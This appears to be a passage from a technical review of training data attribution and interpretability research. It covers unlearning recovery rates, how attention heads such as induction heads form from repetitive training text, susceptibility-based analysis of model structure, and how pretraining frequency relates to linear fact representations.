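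Their measure is the recovery rate:

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after the same retraining}}$$

with both accuracies measured on the untrained facts. For knowledge from pretraining, the rate was at least 88% for all three unlearning methods they tried, which included RMU and a method based on reversed training steps like UnTrac's. Even when they let unlearning damage the model's other abilities severely, much of the knowledge usually came back.

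Unlearning worked better on knowledge from fine-tuning. After the model was fine-tuned on invented birthdays, two of the methods brought the recovery rate below 35%. Guessing among four answers would give a rate of about 28% if the original model scored 90%, so these methods removed nearly all of the information. Tests on recently fine-tuned facts, like the tasks used for UnTrac, can therefore make unlearning look more thorough than it is on facts from pretraining.

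This weakens unlearning as a test of where a skill came from. If accuracy falls after a model unlearns some documents, the unlearning disrupted something the skill needs, but a model that never read the documents might still have learned the skill. The unlearning check on Olmo 3's social reasoning has the same limitation. Researchers also can't easily run the recovery test on a broad capability. Deeb and Roger give the example of coding, where practice on some problems would teach the model to solve others, so recovery wouldn't prove the skill had survived.

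### Five questions about a claimed link

In *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, Matlin and colleagues accept unlearning only as a way to screen ideas before retraining. They distinguish five questions a study might answer, each needing its own evidence.

| Question | Evidence needed | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Which data contributed? | Attribution scores for a stated measurement and counterfactual | Whether the same data will help in later training |
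| What might explain the contribution? | Reading the data for patterns in content, wording and structure, and comparing rival explanations | Whether the model really depends on the pattern |
| Does the relationship predict new outcomes? | Predictions checked against evidence that played no part in making them | Whether a forecast of attribution scores also predicts the effect of changing the data |
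| Does changing the data help? | A comparison that isolates the change and also measures other abilities | Whether the explanation was right, and whether the change works elsewhere |
| How does the data shape the model's computation? | A separately tested account of how data, internal representations and behaviour are connected | Which data to choose next |

A study can answer these questions in any order. The two filtering studies provide strong evidence that changing the data has the intended effect, but they don't test attribution, because neither used influence scores to choose what to remove. IF-Guide used them and provides some evidence on every question except prediction. Coalson and colleagues reused the tokens selected using one model to train others, but always on the same corpus. Matlin and colleagues point out that this doesn't show whether the same kinds of token would matter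 in new text.

### Reusable rules and cheaper filters

Matlin and colleagues argue that attribution should produce rules for choosing data. A ranking of documents, such as the one behind DsDm, applies to the model and corpus used to compute it. A property that explains the ranking could be useful for longer. Suppose attribution showed that worked solutions help with arithmetic only when they write out every intermediate result. A developer could train a small classifier to recognise such solutions and apply it to new corpora without computing more gradients.

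They think this is most needed where common signs of quality fail. In some experiments they cite, text similar to a trusted reference corpus was no more useful than random text. In others, unfiltered data eventually beat filtered data because the model had trained on the smaller filtered set too many times. Explaining these failures might help a developer decide when to use a filter.

One objection is that developers don't need the explanation, because they can filter by a small model's perplexity, train a classifier on examples of good text, or compare a few datasets directly. These methods take less compute than attribution, whose estimates may also be wrong. IF-Guide beat a toxicity classifier in the table above, but the classifier removed whole documents while IF-Guide selected tokens. A token classifier like Rathi and Radford's would be a fairer comparison. Attribution took Coalson and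 colleagues 145 hours on an H100 processor to score a billion tokens with a billion-parameter model, although a smaller model and other savings reduced this to 7.5 hours.

Matlin and colleagues propose an experiment to decide between these views. Researchers would use attribution on one corpus of 10 billion tokens to find a useful property, and turn it into a classifier. They would then use the classifier to choose 10 billion tokens from a separate corpus of 20 billion and train a billion-parameter model on them. Rival methods would choose data from the same corpus, and every method would have the same total budget:

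$$C_{\text{total}} = C_{\text{discovery}} + C_{\text{training}}$$

If finding the property takes 30 units of compute, running a perplexity filter takes 5 and training takes 100, the perplexity method gets the 25-unit difference for more training or for trying more mixtures. The attribution rule passes if it beats the best rival on new tests of the target skill, without lowering accuracy on other skills by more than about 0.5 percentage points or raising perplexity by more than about 1%. If it fails for two different skills, Matlin and colleagues would consider their position refuted at that scale.

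IF-Guide's penalty would fail the perplexity limit in all four models, while ignoring the selected tokens would pass in the one model where Coalson and colleagues report it. The proposed budget also slightly favours attribution, because it doesn't count training the model used to discover the property. This omission matters only when a developer trains that model specially.

Random variation is a bigger problem. The proposal asks for at least three training runs per method. With three runs each and the 2-point standard deviation that Magnusson and colleagues found for some datasets, the difference between two methods on a single benchmark would have a standard error of about 1.6 points, too large to check a limit of 0.5 points. Averaging over many benchmarks would reduce the noise, but detecting a small advantage for either method might still require more than three runs each.

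## Tracing attention heads to the text that forms them

The influence scores in earlier sections estimate how a training example changes the model's output, such as its loss on arithmetic problems. The same calculation can estimate how an example changes one component inside the model. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026) applied it to attention heads, mainly induction heads, then checked the results by retraining small models.

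An induction head works together with a previous-token head in an earlier layer. Suppose a story mentions "Captain Orlov". At the word "Orlov", the previous-token head stores the fact that "Captain" came just before. When "Captain" appears again, the induction head finds the position where that fact is stored and raises the probability that "Orlov" comes next. Each head has four weight matrices. The query and key matrices determine how much attention the head gives to each earlier position, and the value and output matrices determine what information it passes on from there.

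### From a test loss to a single head

The method starts with a measure of how well a head performs its function. For induction heads, Chen and colleagues used the prefix-matching score. They gave the model a string of 8 to 20 random tokens twice in a row. At each token in the second copy, they recorded how much attention the head gave to the token that followed it in the first copy. Knowledge of language doesn't help with random tokens, so a high score must come from matching the pattern. The score starts near 0.1 and rises to between 0.4 and 0.5 as an induction head forms. The researchers analysed only the training text from a window of steps around this rise.

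They next isolated the head's parameters. They used all four matrices for an induction head, but only the query and key matrices for a previous-token head, because its function is just to attend to the correct position.

The third step replaces the test loss with a probe, a function that measures how well the head does its job and changes smoothly with its parameters. For an induction head, the probe is the amount that the head's output directly adds to the logit of the token it should copy. A logit is the raw score that the model converts into a probability. For a previous-token head, the probe is the attention the head gives to the preceding token.

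The last step computes influence within the head's parameters, which have the subscript $s$ here. Apart from a constant factor, the ordinary influence of a training example $z$ on a test loss and its influence on a head are

$$I(z) = -\nabla L(z_{\text{test}})^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z)$$

$$I_{\text{head}}(z) = -\nabla_s f_{\text{probe}}^{\top}\, H_s^{-1}\, \nabla_s L(z)$$

EK-FAC approximates the curvature $H_s$. Both formulas use the model's ordinary loss on the training text, $L(z)$, so the second estimates how learning to predict that text changes the head. A helpful example has a negative score in the first formula, because it lowers the test loss, and a positive score in the second, because it raises the probe's value.

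Restricting the calculation to one head leaves out effects that pass through earlier components. Suppose the probe rises by 1 for each unit of a parameter in the induction head and by 0.5 for each unit of a parameter in the previous-token head, and that the curvature is 1 for both. A training example has a loss gradient of −0.2 for the first parameter and −3 for the second. Its full influence is 0.2 + 1.5 = 1.7, but its score restricted to the induction head is only 0.2. Text that contributes a lot to forming the circuit could therefore rank low. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that summing influence along the whole path would make it impossible to tell which of the two heads a sample had affected.

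### Deleting and duplicating the top samples

Chen and colleagues trained Pythia models with 14, 31, 70 and 160 million parameters from scratch, because the public checkpoints are too far apart to show the heads forming. For the 14-million-parameter model, they scored all 1,024,000 samples in the window from steps 1,000 to 1,999 and selected the top 100,000. They then retrained the model, either ignoring the gradients of these samples or inserting extra copies of them. Across models and types of head, the selected samples made up at most about 10% of the window, except in the duplication experiment for induction heads in the largest model, where they made up 12%.

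At all four model sizes, deleting the selected samples delayed or weakened the heads, and duplicating them made the heads form sooner. Deleting or duplicating the same number of random samples had little effect. A high prefix-matching score shows only that a head attends to the right place, so the researchers also disabled the head in the smallest model and measured how far the correct token's logit fell. This measure ranked the training runs in the same order as the prefix-matching score.

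Many of the top samples were highly repetitive, and some looked like rubbish. One was an XML settings file that repeated nearly identical strings of encoded characters under each colour's name. Others contained LaTeX, database rows, or the letters "Aczg" over and over. A filter that removes low-quality text might well discard some of these samples.

Repeated phrases alone did not explain the effect. Chen and colleagues built a control set that matched the selected samples in repeated two- and three-token sequences and in properties such as subject area. Duplicating the control set strengthened the heads less than duplicating the selected samples did.

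Deleting or duplicating the top samples for one induction head also changed other induction heads, whose own top samples overlapped heavily with them. The same samples scored about ten times lower on most heads of other kinds. A map from data to internal structure could therefore treat induction heads as a group instead of individually, at least in a model this small.

### When a head forms and whether it forms

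The altered runs eventually reached similar induction scores, whether the researchers deleted the influential samples or duplicated them. The selected data mainly affected when the heads formed, rather than whether they formed. Heads also kept strengthening when the researchers ignored a random 95% of the samples in the window.

The top 10% of samples account for at most about half of the total positive influence, so deleting them leaves plenty of useful text. Chen and colleagues describe a head as forming through a steady accumulation of signal. Suppose a head needs 100 units and the corpus supplies 0.1 units per step, so the head forms at step 1,000. If the deleted samples supplied half of the signal, the head forms at step 2,000. A researcher who compared the two models at step 1,500 would conclude that the samples were essential, but the same comparison at step 3,000 would suggest that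 they didn't matter. A link between training data and a head is therefore incomplete unless it specifies when in training the researcher measured the effect.

Randomly removing 95% of the samples left about 51 of the 1,024 in each training step, and these still included the usual share of XML and LaTeX. The result shows that the corpus supplies more signal than a head needs to keep developing, but not that a head can form without repetitive text.

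Stronger interventions can stop heads from forming. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) changed the weight of individual tokens in the training of a 3-million-parameter language model, choosing the tokens by their susceptibilities (estimates of how strongly each component responds to a shift in the data). Giving more weight to tokens that fit the induction pattern made the induction circuit form sooner, and giving them less weight delayed the circuit or prevented it from forming. Reweighting affects the pattern wherever it occurs, whereas deleting the top 10% of samples leaves weaker examples throughout the corpus.

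Chen and colleagues also found that influential samples were spread evenly over the window, even though the induction score rises suddenly. Samples from early, middle or late in the window were roughly interchangeable. This is compatible with the finding by Lee, Smith and colleagues that influence can peak during a transition. Chen and colleagues' algorithm scores all the samples with one set of weights, so the even spread describes where useful text appears in the corpus, while the peak describes how the effect of the same text changes as the weights change.

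### How much repetition is enough

In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider instead controlled two statistics of the training text. Frequency, $P_A$, is the share of tokens at which some token A returns after an earlier A that was followed by B. Reliability, $P_B$, is the probability that B follows again. They used the word-pair statistics of web pages to generate text with 60 combinations of frequency and reliability, and trained a 50-million-parameter model on each.

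The models divided fairly cleanly into those with induction heads and those without. The fitted boundary is

$$P_B = 0.156 \times P_A^{-0.378}$$

B has to follow about 37% of the time if 10% of tokens are returns of this kind, and about 89% of the time if only 1% are.

Reliability mattered more than twice as much as frequency. With a frequency of 90% and a reliability of 10%, 9% of tokens completed a repeated pair, and no induction head formed. Swapping the two values kept the number of repeated pairs the same, but a head formed. This result may help explain why XML ranks so high. In ordinary prose, "the" recurs constantly but is usually followed by a different word, while a tag in a settings file is often followed by the same text. The result also suggests that Chen and colleagues' experiment would be better controlled if the samples were matched on reliability as well as on repeated sequences.

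Repetition was necessary but not sufficient for induction heads to form. In fully synthetic text where each token was independent of the one before, even the highest repetition rate produced no induction heads by the prefix-matching score, though other measures showed some similar behaviour. Near the boundary, at a frequency of 10% and a reliability of 30%, heads formed only when word frequencies were steeply uneven, as in natural language, and words fell into categories. Chan and colleagues had found a similar role for uneven frequencies in image models.

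Aoyama and colleagues also predicted when induction heads begin to form in natural text. With a batch of $B$ passages per training step and $C$ tokens per passage, the number of steps is approximately

$$U = \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\, C^{0.62}}$$

Doubling the passage length cuts the number of steps before the heads appear by about 35%, but the model reads about 30% more tokens in those steps. The correlation between predicted and observed token counts was 0.986. This makes the formula look more accurate than it is, because both counts include the number of tokens per step as a factor, and that number ranged from about 500 to 2 million.

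In this experiment, changing the share of passages with repeated word pairs changed how fast the induction score rose, but had no statistically significant effect on when the rise began. Chen and colleagues' delays are compatible with this, since a head whose score rises more slowly takes longer to reach any given level. The test for an effect on the starting point was also weak, because it used only a handful of runs. In those runs, more repetition was correlated with an earlier start (−0.64).

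Model size did not affect when the rise started in models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters. It may matter in smaller models. Chen and colleagues' windows ended earlier as size increased, at about step 2,000 for 14 million parameters, 1,200 for 31 million, 1,000 for 70 million and 800 for 160 million. But these windows mark the end of the rise, which depends on how fast the rise was as well as when it started.

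### The link to in-context learning

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) argued that induction heads play a major role in in-context learning in general, not only in literal copying, partly because the two appear at about the same time in training. Chen and colleagues used their interventions to test this connection. They measured in-context learning as the loss on the 500th token of a text minus the average loss on the first 50, so a more negative number means that the model makes better use of earlier text. Deleting the samples that influence induction heads weakened the heads and in-context learning together, and duplicating those samples strengthened both.

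Because this was an experiment, we can conclude that the selected text affected both the heads and in-context learning. But the heads may not have caused the improvement, because repetitive text could also train other components that use earlier text. Chen and colleagues call their result direct causal evidence for the link, but accept that there could be hidden confounders.

The way in-context learning is measured is another problem, because the term often means few-shot learning, where a model works out a task from a few examples in its prompt. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, found that few-shot accuracy and the loss-based score depend on different heads. They disabled heads in 12 trained models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Few-shot accuracy depended mainly on function-vector heads, which carry a compact representation of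 the task that the examples demonstrate. In models above a billion parameters, disabling induction heads but not the main function-vector heads reduced few-shot accuracy about as little as disabling random heads.

Induction heads had more effect on the loss-based score, but only in the larger models. In models with fewer than 160 million parameters, disabling these heads changed that score no more than disabling random heads. Three of Chen and colleagues' four models are this small, which makes it more plausible that the selected text improved their scores partly through components other than induction heads.

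Yin and Steinhardt also found that some function-vector heads begin as induction heads early in training. Induction heads could therefore be a necessary stage even if a finished model hardly needs them for few-shot tasks. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested this by training a billion-parameter model with no loss on tokens that it could predict by continuing a repeated pair. These made up 31.7% of the tokens and remained in the model's input.

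Accuracy at copying random sequences was 66% lower than in a normally trained model. Only one of the 128 attention heads ever scored above 80% on prefix matching, compared with 12 in the normal model. A control that excluded the same number of randomly chosen tokens copied almost as well as the normal model, at least for the 5,000 steps the researchers ran it.

The model with weakened copying still learned from examples. It averaged 19.5% on 34 tasks, such as naming Egypt's capital after seeing two other countries paired with their capitals, while the normal model averaged 20.6%. In some tasks, the correct answer often appeared among the examples, so the normal model could copy it. When the researchers excluded examples that contained the answer, the model with weakened copying outscored the normal model, 22.1% to 15.1%.

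Şahin and colleagues also found that the loss-based score got worse during training in the model with weakened copying, even though its few-shot ability developed. When they calculated the score only on tokens that copying couldn't predict, the normal model's sudden improvement disappeared. Chen and colleagues' result is therefore good evidence that repetitive text improves a model's use of repeated context, but much weaker evidence about few-shot learning. One strong induction head and some weaker ones survived Şahin and colleagues' training, so few-shot learning may still need a small amount of induction.

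### Synthetic text from a small model

Chen and colleagues then used the influence scores to design new training text. They gave the 2,000 most influential samples for the 14-million-parameter model to DeepSeek-V3, a large language model, which extracted about 900 structural patterns and wrote programs to generate text that fits them. They inserted 10,000 to 100,000 generated samples into training near when induction heads form, and measured the heads at the end of the window.

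| Model | Source of the patterns | Score without synthetic text | Score with it | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 14M model | 0.432 | 0.485 | 12.3% |
| 31M | 14M model | 0.472 | 0.523 | 10.8% |
| 70M | 14M model | 0.304 | 0.352 | 15.8% |
| 160M | 14M model | 0.508 | 0.558 | 9.8% |
| 160M | 160M model | 0.508 | 0.521 | 2.6% |

In absolute terms, the patterns from the smallest model raised the score by about 0.05 at every model size. The researchers measured these gains before training was complete, so they reflect faster learning. Loss on ordinary text and on a set of factual questions barely changed.

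The largest model gained more from the 14-million-parameter model's patterns than from its own. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that the same structures drive induction heads at every size. If so, researchers could save compute by finding those structures in a small model. However, the comparison uses only a single pair of results at one size.

Matlin and colleagues want attribution to produce reusable rules. Patterns that work in newly generated text come closer to this than a ranking of existing documents does. But the rule may be simpler than the procedure used to find it. Aoyama and colleagues' boundary suggests that a short program that repeats word pairs often and reliably might work as well as the synthetic text. Chen and colleagues compared the synthetic text with influential natural text and with random samples, but not with the output of such a program.

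In the 14-million-parameter model, synthetic text worked better than natural text in amounts of up to 50,000 samples, but natural text worked better at 100,000. Chen and colleagues suggest that the 900 or so patterns in the synthetic text had become too repetitive by then.

### Larger models and more complex mechanisms

The retraining experiments cover only small models and two simple kinds of head. Chen and colleagues also computed scores for OLMo 2 models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, but nobody retrained these models to test the scores. Scoring the larger model took 384 hours on A100 processors. The top samples included lists of month names with figures and lists of similar search phrases, so the repetition was often in the structure rather than the exact words. The scores could also identify text that maintains the heads instead of text that creates them, because the available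 checkpoints may come too late. Aoyama and colleagues note that the earliest ones for OLMo models follow about 4 billion tokens of training, when induction heads have probably already formed.

Heads in larger models also seem to compensate for one another. In the 14-million-parameter model, the interventions changed heads' scores by at most about 0.1, mostly in the same direction. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head's score fell by 0.26 while other heads grew stronger. Those heads may have made up for much of the loss, so a researcher who tracked only the first head would overestimate the damage to the model's ability to copy. Chen and colleagues cite other work in which structurally different circuits carry out the same task, so the text that forms one circuit may not be the only text that can produce the ability.

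A more complex behaviour, such as refusing a request, may have no single head to trace. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) instead fits a linear formula that predicts a model's tendency to refuse from a selection of its sparse-autoencoder features. It then estimates how each fine-tuning example changes the formula, either by changing how active the features are or by changing the model's output probabilities. Several features can therefore contribute to one behaviour, but the estimates can only be as good as the formula's description of how the model decides to refuse.

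## Using data to find structure inside a model

Chen and colleagues knew which attention heads they wanted to explain before they searched for the text that formed them. Researchers studying an unfamiliar model usually don't know which components matter or what they do. The training data can help, because a component that formed in response to a pattern in the text should react when that pattern becomes more or less common. Measuring these reactions lets researchers group components without first guessing their functions.

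### Shifting the data and measuring the response

Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, borrowed this idea from physics, where magnetic susceptibility measures how strongly a material responds to a weak magnetic field. In their method, a small shift in the data plays the part of the field. If $q$ is the distribution of the training text and $q'$ is one kind of text, such as code, the shifted distribution is

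$$q_h = (1-h)\,q + h\,q'$$

For example, $h = 0.01$ replaces 1% of the text with code.

The next step is to choose something to measure in a component $C$, such as an attention head. Baker and colleagues change only that component's weights and record how much the loss on the training text rises:

$$\phi_C(w) = L(w) - L(w^*)$$

where $w^*$ are the trained weights. They average $\phi_C$ over many settings of the weights near $w^*$, with low-loss settings more likely than high-loss ones. The susceptibility is the rate at which this average changes as the data shift:

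$$\chi = \frac{1}{n\beta}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial h}\langle \phi_C \rangle_h\ \text{ at }\ h = 0$$

The constant $n\beta$ controls how strongly the averaging favours low-loss settings.

Nobody has to retrain the model, or even sample new weights for each shift, because the derivative equals a covariance under the original data:

$$\chi = -\text{Cov}(\phi_C,\ \Delta L), \qquad \Delta L = L_{q'} - L$$

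Here $L_{q'}$ is the loss on code. When code becomes more common, settings of the weights that have a high loss on code become less likely. If those settings also have a high $\phi_C$, the average of $\phi_C$ falls and the susceptibility is negative.

Suppose only the component's weights can vary, and they have two equally likely settings. In the first, $\phi_C$ is 0.1 and $\Delta L$ is 0.2. In the second, they are 0.3 and 0.6. In each setting, $\phi_C$ is 0.1 from its average and $\Delta L$ is 0.2 from its average, in the same direction, so the covariance is 0.02 and the susceptibility is −0.02.

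A real component has far too many possible settings to list, so Baker and colleagues draw samples with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). Starting from the trained weights, SGLD repeatedly takes a small step that lowers the loss and adds random noise. A penalty keeps the samples close to the starting point, so the probability of a setting $w$ is proportional to

$$\exp\Big(-n\beta L_n(w) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w - w^*\rVert^2\Big)$$

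where $L_n$ is the loss on a sample of training text and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. Each component needs its own run, in which only its weights move, and the estimate also uses one run in which all the weights move. Lee, Smith and colleagues estimated influence between training examples in much the same way. If $\phi_C$ is replaced by the loss on a test example, the susceptibility becomes an influence score. Baker and colleagues say that the effect of SGLD's settings on the estimates is still poorly understood.

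### Grouping attention heads

Baker and colleagues tested the method on a model with 3 million parameters and two layers of eight attention heads, trained on part of the Pile. They measured how each head responded when a single token became more common in its context, put the results in a table with a row for each token and a column for each head, and subtracted each head's average. A negative entry then suggests that the head helps predict the token, and a positive entry suggests that it works against predicting it.

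They then used principal component analysis, which finds the patterns that account for most of the variation in a table. The three largest patterns were these.

| Pattern | Share of variation (first layer, second layer) | Tokens it distinguishes | Heads it distinguishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.3%, 99.1% | Word endings, repeated pairs and closing brackets from word starts and spaces | None; all heads respond alike |
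| 2 | 1.8%, 0.4% | Repeated pairs from word endings | The induction circuit from the other heads |
| 3 | 0.7%, 0.1% | Closing brackets from other tokens | Known bracket-matching heads, less clearly |

The second pattern put five heads on one side: two induction heads, two previous-token heads and a head that attends to the current token. The other eleven, including six that mainly predict common short phrases, were on the opposite side. The same separation appeared in all four models trained from different random starting weights.

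Earlier studies had already identified these groups by disabling heads, so finding them again tests the method rather than revealing new structure. The induction circuit also showed up in a pattern that accounts for less than 2% of the variation. A researcher with an unfamiliar model would have to inspect many such minor patterns, most of which may be unimportant.

A head's susceptibility to a token was also almost uncorrelated with the change in the token's loss when the researchers disabled the head. Baker and colleagues take this as evidence that susceptibilities contain new information. But it also means a large susceptibility doesn't show that the model needs the head to predict that token. Researchers can use the table to choose which heads to study, but they need other experiments to find out what those heads do.

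The table can also help researchers choose which inputs to test a head on. In text from scientific papers, one head had positive susceptibilities for "to" in ordinary sentences and negative ones for the same token in `\to`, the LaTeX command for an arrow. Someone who tested this head only on English sentences would miss the second pattern.

### Patterns that nobody had listed

Baker and colleagues labelled the tokens with six categories they had defined in advance. Later work looked for structure without predefined categories. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) mapped tokens throughout training, placing them close together if the heads responded to them similarly. The maps showed the induction circuit forming. They also showed an unexpected strip of spacing tokens, which the researchers called the spacing fin and interpreted as a structure for counting spaces. The maps developed similarly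 in models with different random seeds.

Wang and Murfet tested whether the data caused this strip. When they replaced each run of spaces in the training text with a single space and trained a new model, the strip broke up. In another experiment, they replaced half of the closing curly brackets with runs of up to 50 brackets, and a similar strip of brackets appeared. Changing the text therefore affected how the model organises these tokens, although a strip on a map doesn't show which computation produces it.

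Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, applied the method to Pythia-14M. They measured susceptibilities for 780,000 tokens from 13 parts of the Pile and linked each token to the tokens with the most similar susceptibilities. They then searched for groups of tokens with many links to each other and few to other tokens. They found 510, including groups of words that start sentences, variable names in mathematics, and commas in lists of email addresses.

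They explain the groups with a formula for a token $y$ in context $x$:

$$\chi_{xy} = \sum_{\alpha,\beta} s_{\alpha\beta}(xy)\,\chi_{\alpha\beta} - \bar\chi$$

Each $s_{\alpha\beta}$ measures how much a statistical pattern in the text explains why $y$ follows $x$, and $\chi_{\alpha\beta}$ is the model's response to that pattern. The last term makes the average zero. Two tokens that follow their contexts for similar reasons should therefore produce similar responses. Nobody can calculate the patterns for real text, because that would require the full distribution of language. The groups are therefore consistent with the theory but don't test it directly.

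Half of the groups matched features that sparse autoencoders had found in a 70-million-parameter Pythia model. This is good evidence that the matched groups are real, because the two methods work very differently. The unmatched half could be structure the autoencoders missed, differences between the two models, or errors. Gordon and colleagues also measured the same tokens in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters and report that the groups remained coherent. This shows that patterns from the small model persist in larger ones, but not that the method can find the more complex patterns that only the larger models have learned.

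Cost is less of an obstacle. Baker and colleagues spent about $2,000 to measure all 384 heads of a 410-million-parameter model at one checkpoint, and about $5,000 for a 1.4-billion-parameter model. They expect no practical barrier to scaling the method up to 10 billion parameters, but doubt that principal component analysis alone will find interesting structure in larger models.

### From a desired structure to the data

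Wang and Murfet run the calculation in reverse, which they call patterning. Let $d\mu$ list the changes in the measurements of all the components, and let $dh$ list the changes in the weights of different kinds of data. For small changes,

$$d\mu = \chi\, dh$$

where $\chi$ is now the whole table of susceptibilities. To get a desired change in the components, they solve for the data:

$$dh = \chi^{\dagger}\, d\mu_{\text{target}}$$

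The pseudoinverse $\chi^{\dagger}$ picks the smallest change in the data that produces the target, if any change can.

Suppose that adding one unit of repetitive text raises head A's measurement by 2 and head B's by 1, while adding one unit of legal text raises head B's by 1 and leaves head A's unchanged. To raise A's measurement by 2 without changing B's, a developer would add one unit of repetitive text and remove one unit of legal text. If the heads barely respond to the available data, the formula may give a very large change in the data, but susceptibilities only describe the effects of small changes.

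Baker and colleagues sped up the formation of the induction circuit, or prevented it, by reweighting the tokens at one end of the second pattern in their table. Models normally formed one or two induction heads, but often formed three when these tokens had four times their usual weight. Because the researchers trained four models at each weight, this is strong evidence that the data caused the difference. But removing these tokens from the loss also changed how heads responded to numbers, parts of words and opening brackets, so the intervention affected more than induction. Someone who already knew that induction heads complete repeated pairs could also have chosen similar tokens by hand, but none of the four weightings used this simpler method.

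A second experiment tested whether the method could choose between two algorithms. Small transformers learned to classify strings of brackets as valid or invalid. A model could succeed by checking either that the brackets were properly nested or only that there were equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, because every training example satisfied both rules or neither. After training, the researchers tested the models on strings like "))((", which have equal numbers but are not properly nested, to see which rule each model had learned.

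To influence the choice, Wang and Murfet used the local learning coefficient $\lambda$, which measures how tightly a solution constrains the weights. If two solutions $A$ and $B$ have the same loss on $n$ examples, Bayesian theory gives approximately

$$\log \frac{p(A)}{p(B)} \approx (\lambda_B - \lambda_A)\log n$$

With a million examples and a difference of 0.5, solution $A$ is about a thousand times as likely as $B$. Ordinary training isn't Bayesian, but Wang and Murfet hypothesise that it favours the same solutions.

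The researchers measured which training strings would raise the coefficient of each solution, generated more strings of those kinds, and trained 100 models on each version of the data. Models trained on the original data rejected an average of 31% of the strings that were balanced but badly nested. When the added strings were nested except for an extra pair of closing brackets, the average fell to 0.4%, and all 100 models used the counting rule. When the added strings instead had nearly equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, the average was 49.7%.

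Both changes moved the models in the intended direction, but only the first worked for the expected reason. The second set of strings should have raised the coefficient of the counting solution, but it lowered the coefficients of both solutions, with a larger drop for the nesting solution. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change in the data was too large for a formula about tiny changes. Retraining can therefore confirm that the chosen data has the desired effect even when the explanation for that effect is wrong.

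### How often a fact appears and how the model stores it

Simple counts of the training data can also tell researchers where to look for structure. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied relations such as the one between a country and its capital. For some relations, a single linear formula approximates much of the model's computation:

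$$o \approx W s + b$$

where $s$ is the activation at the subject, such as "Miles Davis", in a middle layer, and $o$ is the final activation from which the model predicts "trumpet". The same $W$ and $b$ have to work for other musicians and their instruments. The researchers calculated $W$ by averaging the derivatives of $o$ with respect to $s$ over eight examples, then scaled it for each relation.

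To test a formula, they used it to edit the subject's activation so that the model would give another subject's answer, for example that Miles Davis plays the guitar. The causality score is the share of edits that succeed. They compared each relation's score with how often the subject and object of its facts appeared in the same training sequence, on average. For the OLMo models, they counted occurrences of about 10,000 terms in the training batches, which contained around 2 trillion tokens.

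The causality score had a correlation of 0.82 with how often the subjects and objects appeared together, 0.66 with how often the subjects appeared, and 0.59 with how often the objects appeared. Causality scores averaged above 0.9 once the subjects and objects had appeared together about 1,000 times in OLMo-7B, 2,000 times in GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, and 4,000 times in OLMo-1B. In the OLMo models, relations that passed the threshold early in training usually had a good linear formula by then, even after only 41 billion tokens. Three models are too few to say how the threshold depends on model size.

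A model can also answer questions about a relation that a linear formula captures poorly. OLMo-7B correctly named a star's constellation 84% of the time after seeing a few examples, but the formula's causality score was only 44%. These stars and constellations appeared together about 21 times on average in the training data. A researcher who wants to study linear representations in a model of this size should start with relations well above the threshold and not assume that a failed search means the model lacks the knowledge.

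The causality score shows that editing the activations changes the answer, but it doesn't show that more frequent pairs made the representation linear. Merullo and colleagues report correlations from existing data, and common facts differ from rare ones in other ways, such as appearing in more varied wording. Varied wording helped Allen-Zhu and Li's models link facts to a person's name, so some of the apparent effect of frequency may come from variety. Researchers could separate the two by retraining with the same number of added mentions in either identical or varied sentences.

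### Estimating counts in data that nobody has released

Merullo and colleagues also used the representations to estimate how often a term appeared in training. They fitted a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, to predict counts from the quality of the linear formulas, the language model's accuracy, and the probability it gave to the correct answer. They fitted it on either OLMo-7B or GPT-J and tested it on the other, treating the second model's training data as secret. The table shows how often the estimate was within a factor of ten of the true count.

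| Count | Tested on | With measures of linearity | With probabilities and accuracy only | Always predicting the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | GPT-J | 65% | 42% | 31% |
| Object | OLMo-7B | 49% | 41% | 41% |
| Subject and object together | GPT-J | 76% | 66% | 57% |
| Subject and object together | OLMo-7B | 68% | 60% | 67% |

Linearity clearly helped with object counts in GPT-J, but the other gains are small compared with the uncertainties of about 7 to 17 percentage points. Individual estimates can be far off. For Boötes, the constellation of the star Arcturus, the estimate was 974,550 and the true count was 2,817. For Princess Diana, the true count was 27,094, but the estimate was 5,826 with Prince William as the subject and 131 with Prince Harry.

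These estimates might show roughly how well a corpus covers a subject, but they can't show whether it included a particular document. They require the model's weights and the total amount of training text, which was used to scale the estimates between models. The approach therefore suits models whose makers release the weights but not the data, and can't be applied to a model available only through a chat window.

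### Dating structure with checkpoints

Checkpoints can show when a structure appeared, which narrows down the training data that might have produced it. In *Time Course MechInterp*, Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) followed the components that OLMo-7B uses to recall 160 facts. They studied 40 checkpoints from the first 838 billion tokens of training, plus the final model. For each token, they traced backwards through the network and kept the attention heads that contributed most to the prediction.

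Heads counted as general if they contributed to more than a tenth of all tokens in the test sentences. Other heads contributed mainly to answers about one relation or to the answer for one fact. The number of active heads rose from 113 to 423 out of 1,024.

| Role | Heads at the first checkpoint | Heads in the final model |
|---|---|---|
| General | 94 | 233 |
| Answers about one relation | 8 | 78 |
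| Answer for one fact | 11 | 99 |

The heads for single facts changed most. When the last of the 40 checkpoints was compared with the final model, the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either set was only 0.2. Two sets of 100 heads with this score would share about 33. However, the final model had trained on almost 1.9 trillion more tokens. Some of the turnover may also come from the definition, because many answers are only a few tokens long and a head can gain or lose this role because of one token.

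The feed-forward layers (also called multilayer perceptrons) seemed much more stable. But Hakimi and colleagues treated each layer's thousands of neurons as a single component, so each layer was likely to look general whatever its individual neurons did.

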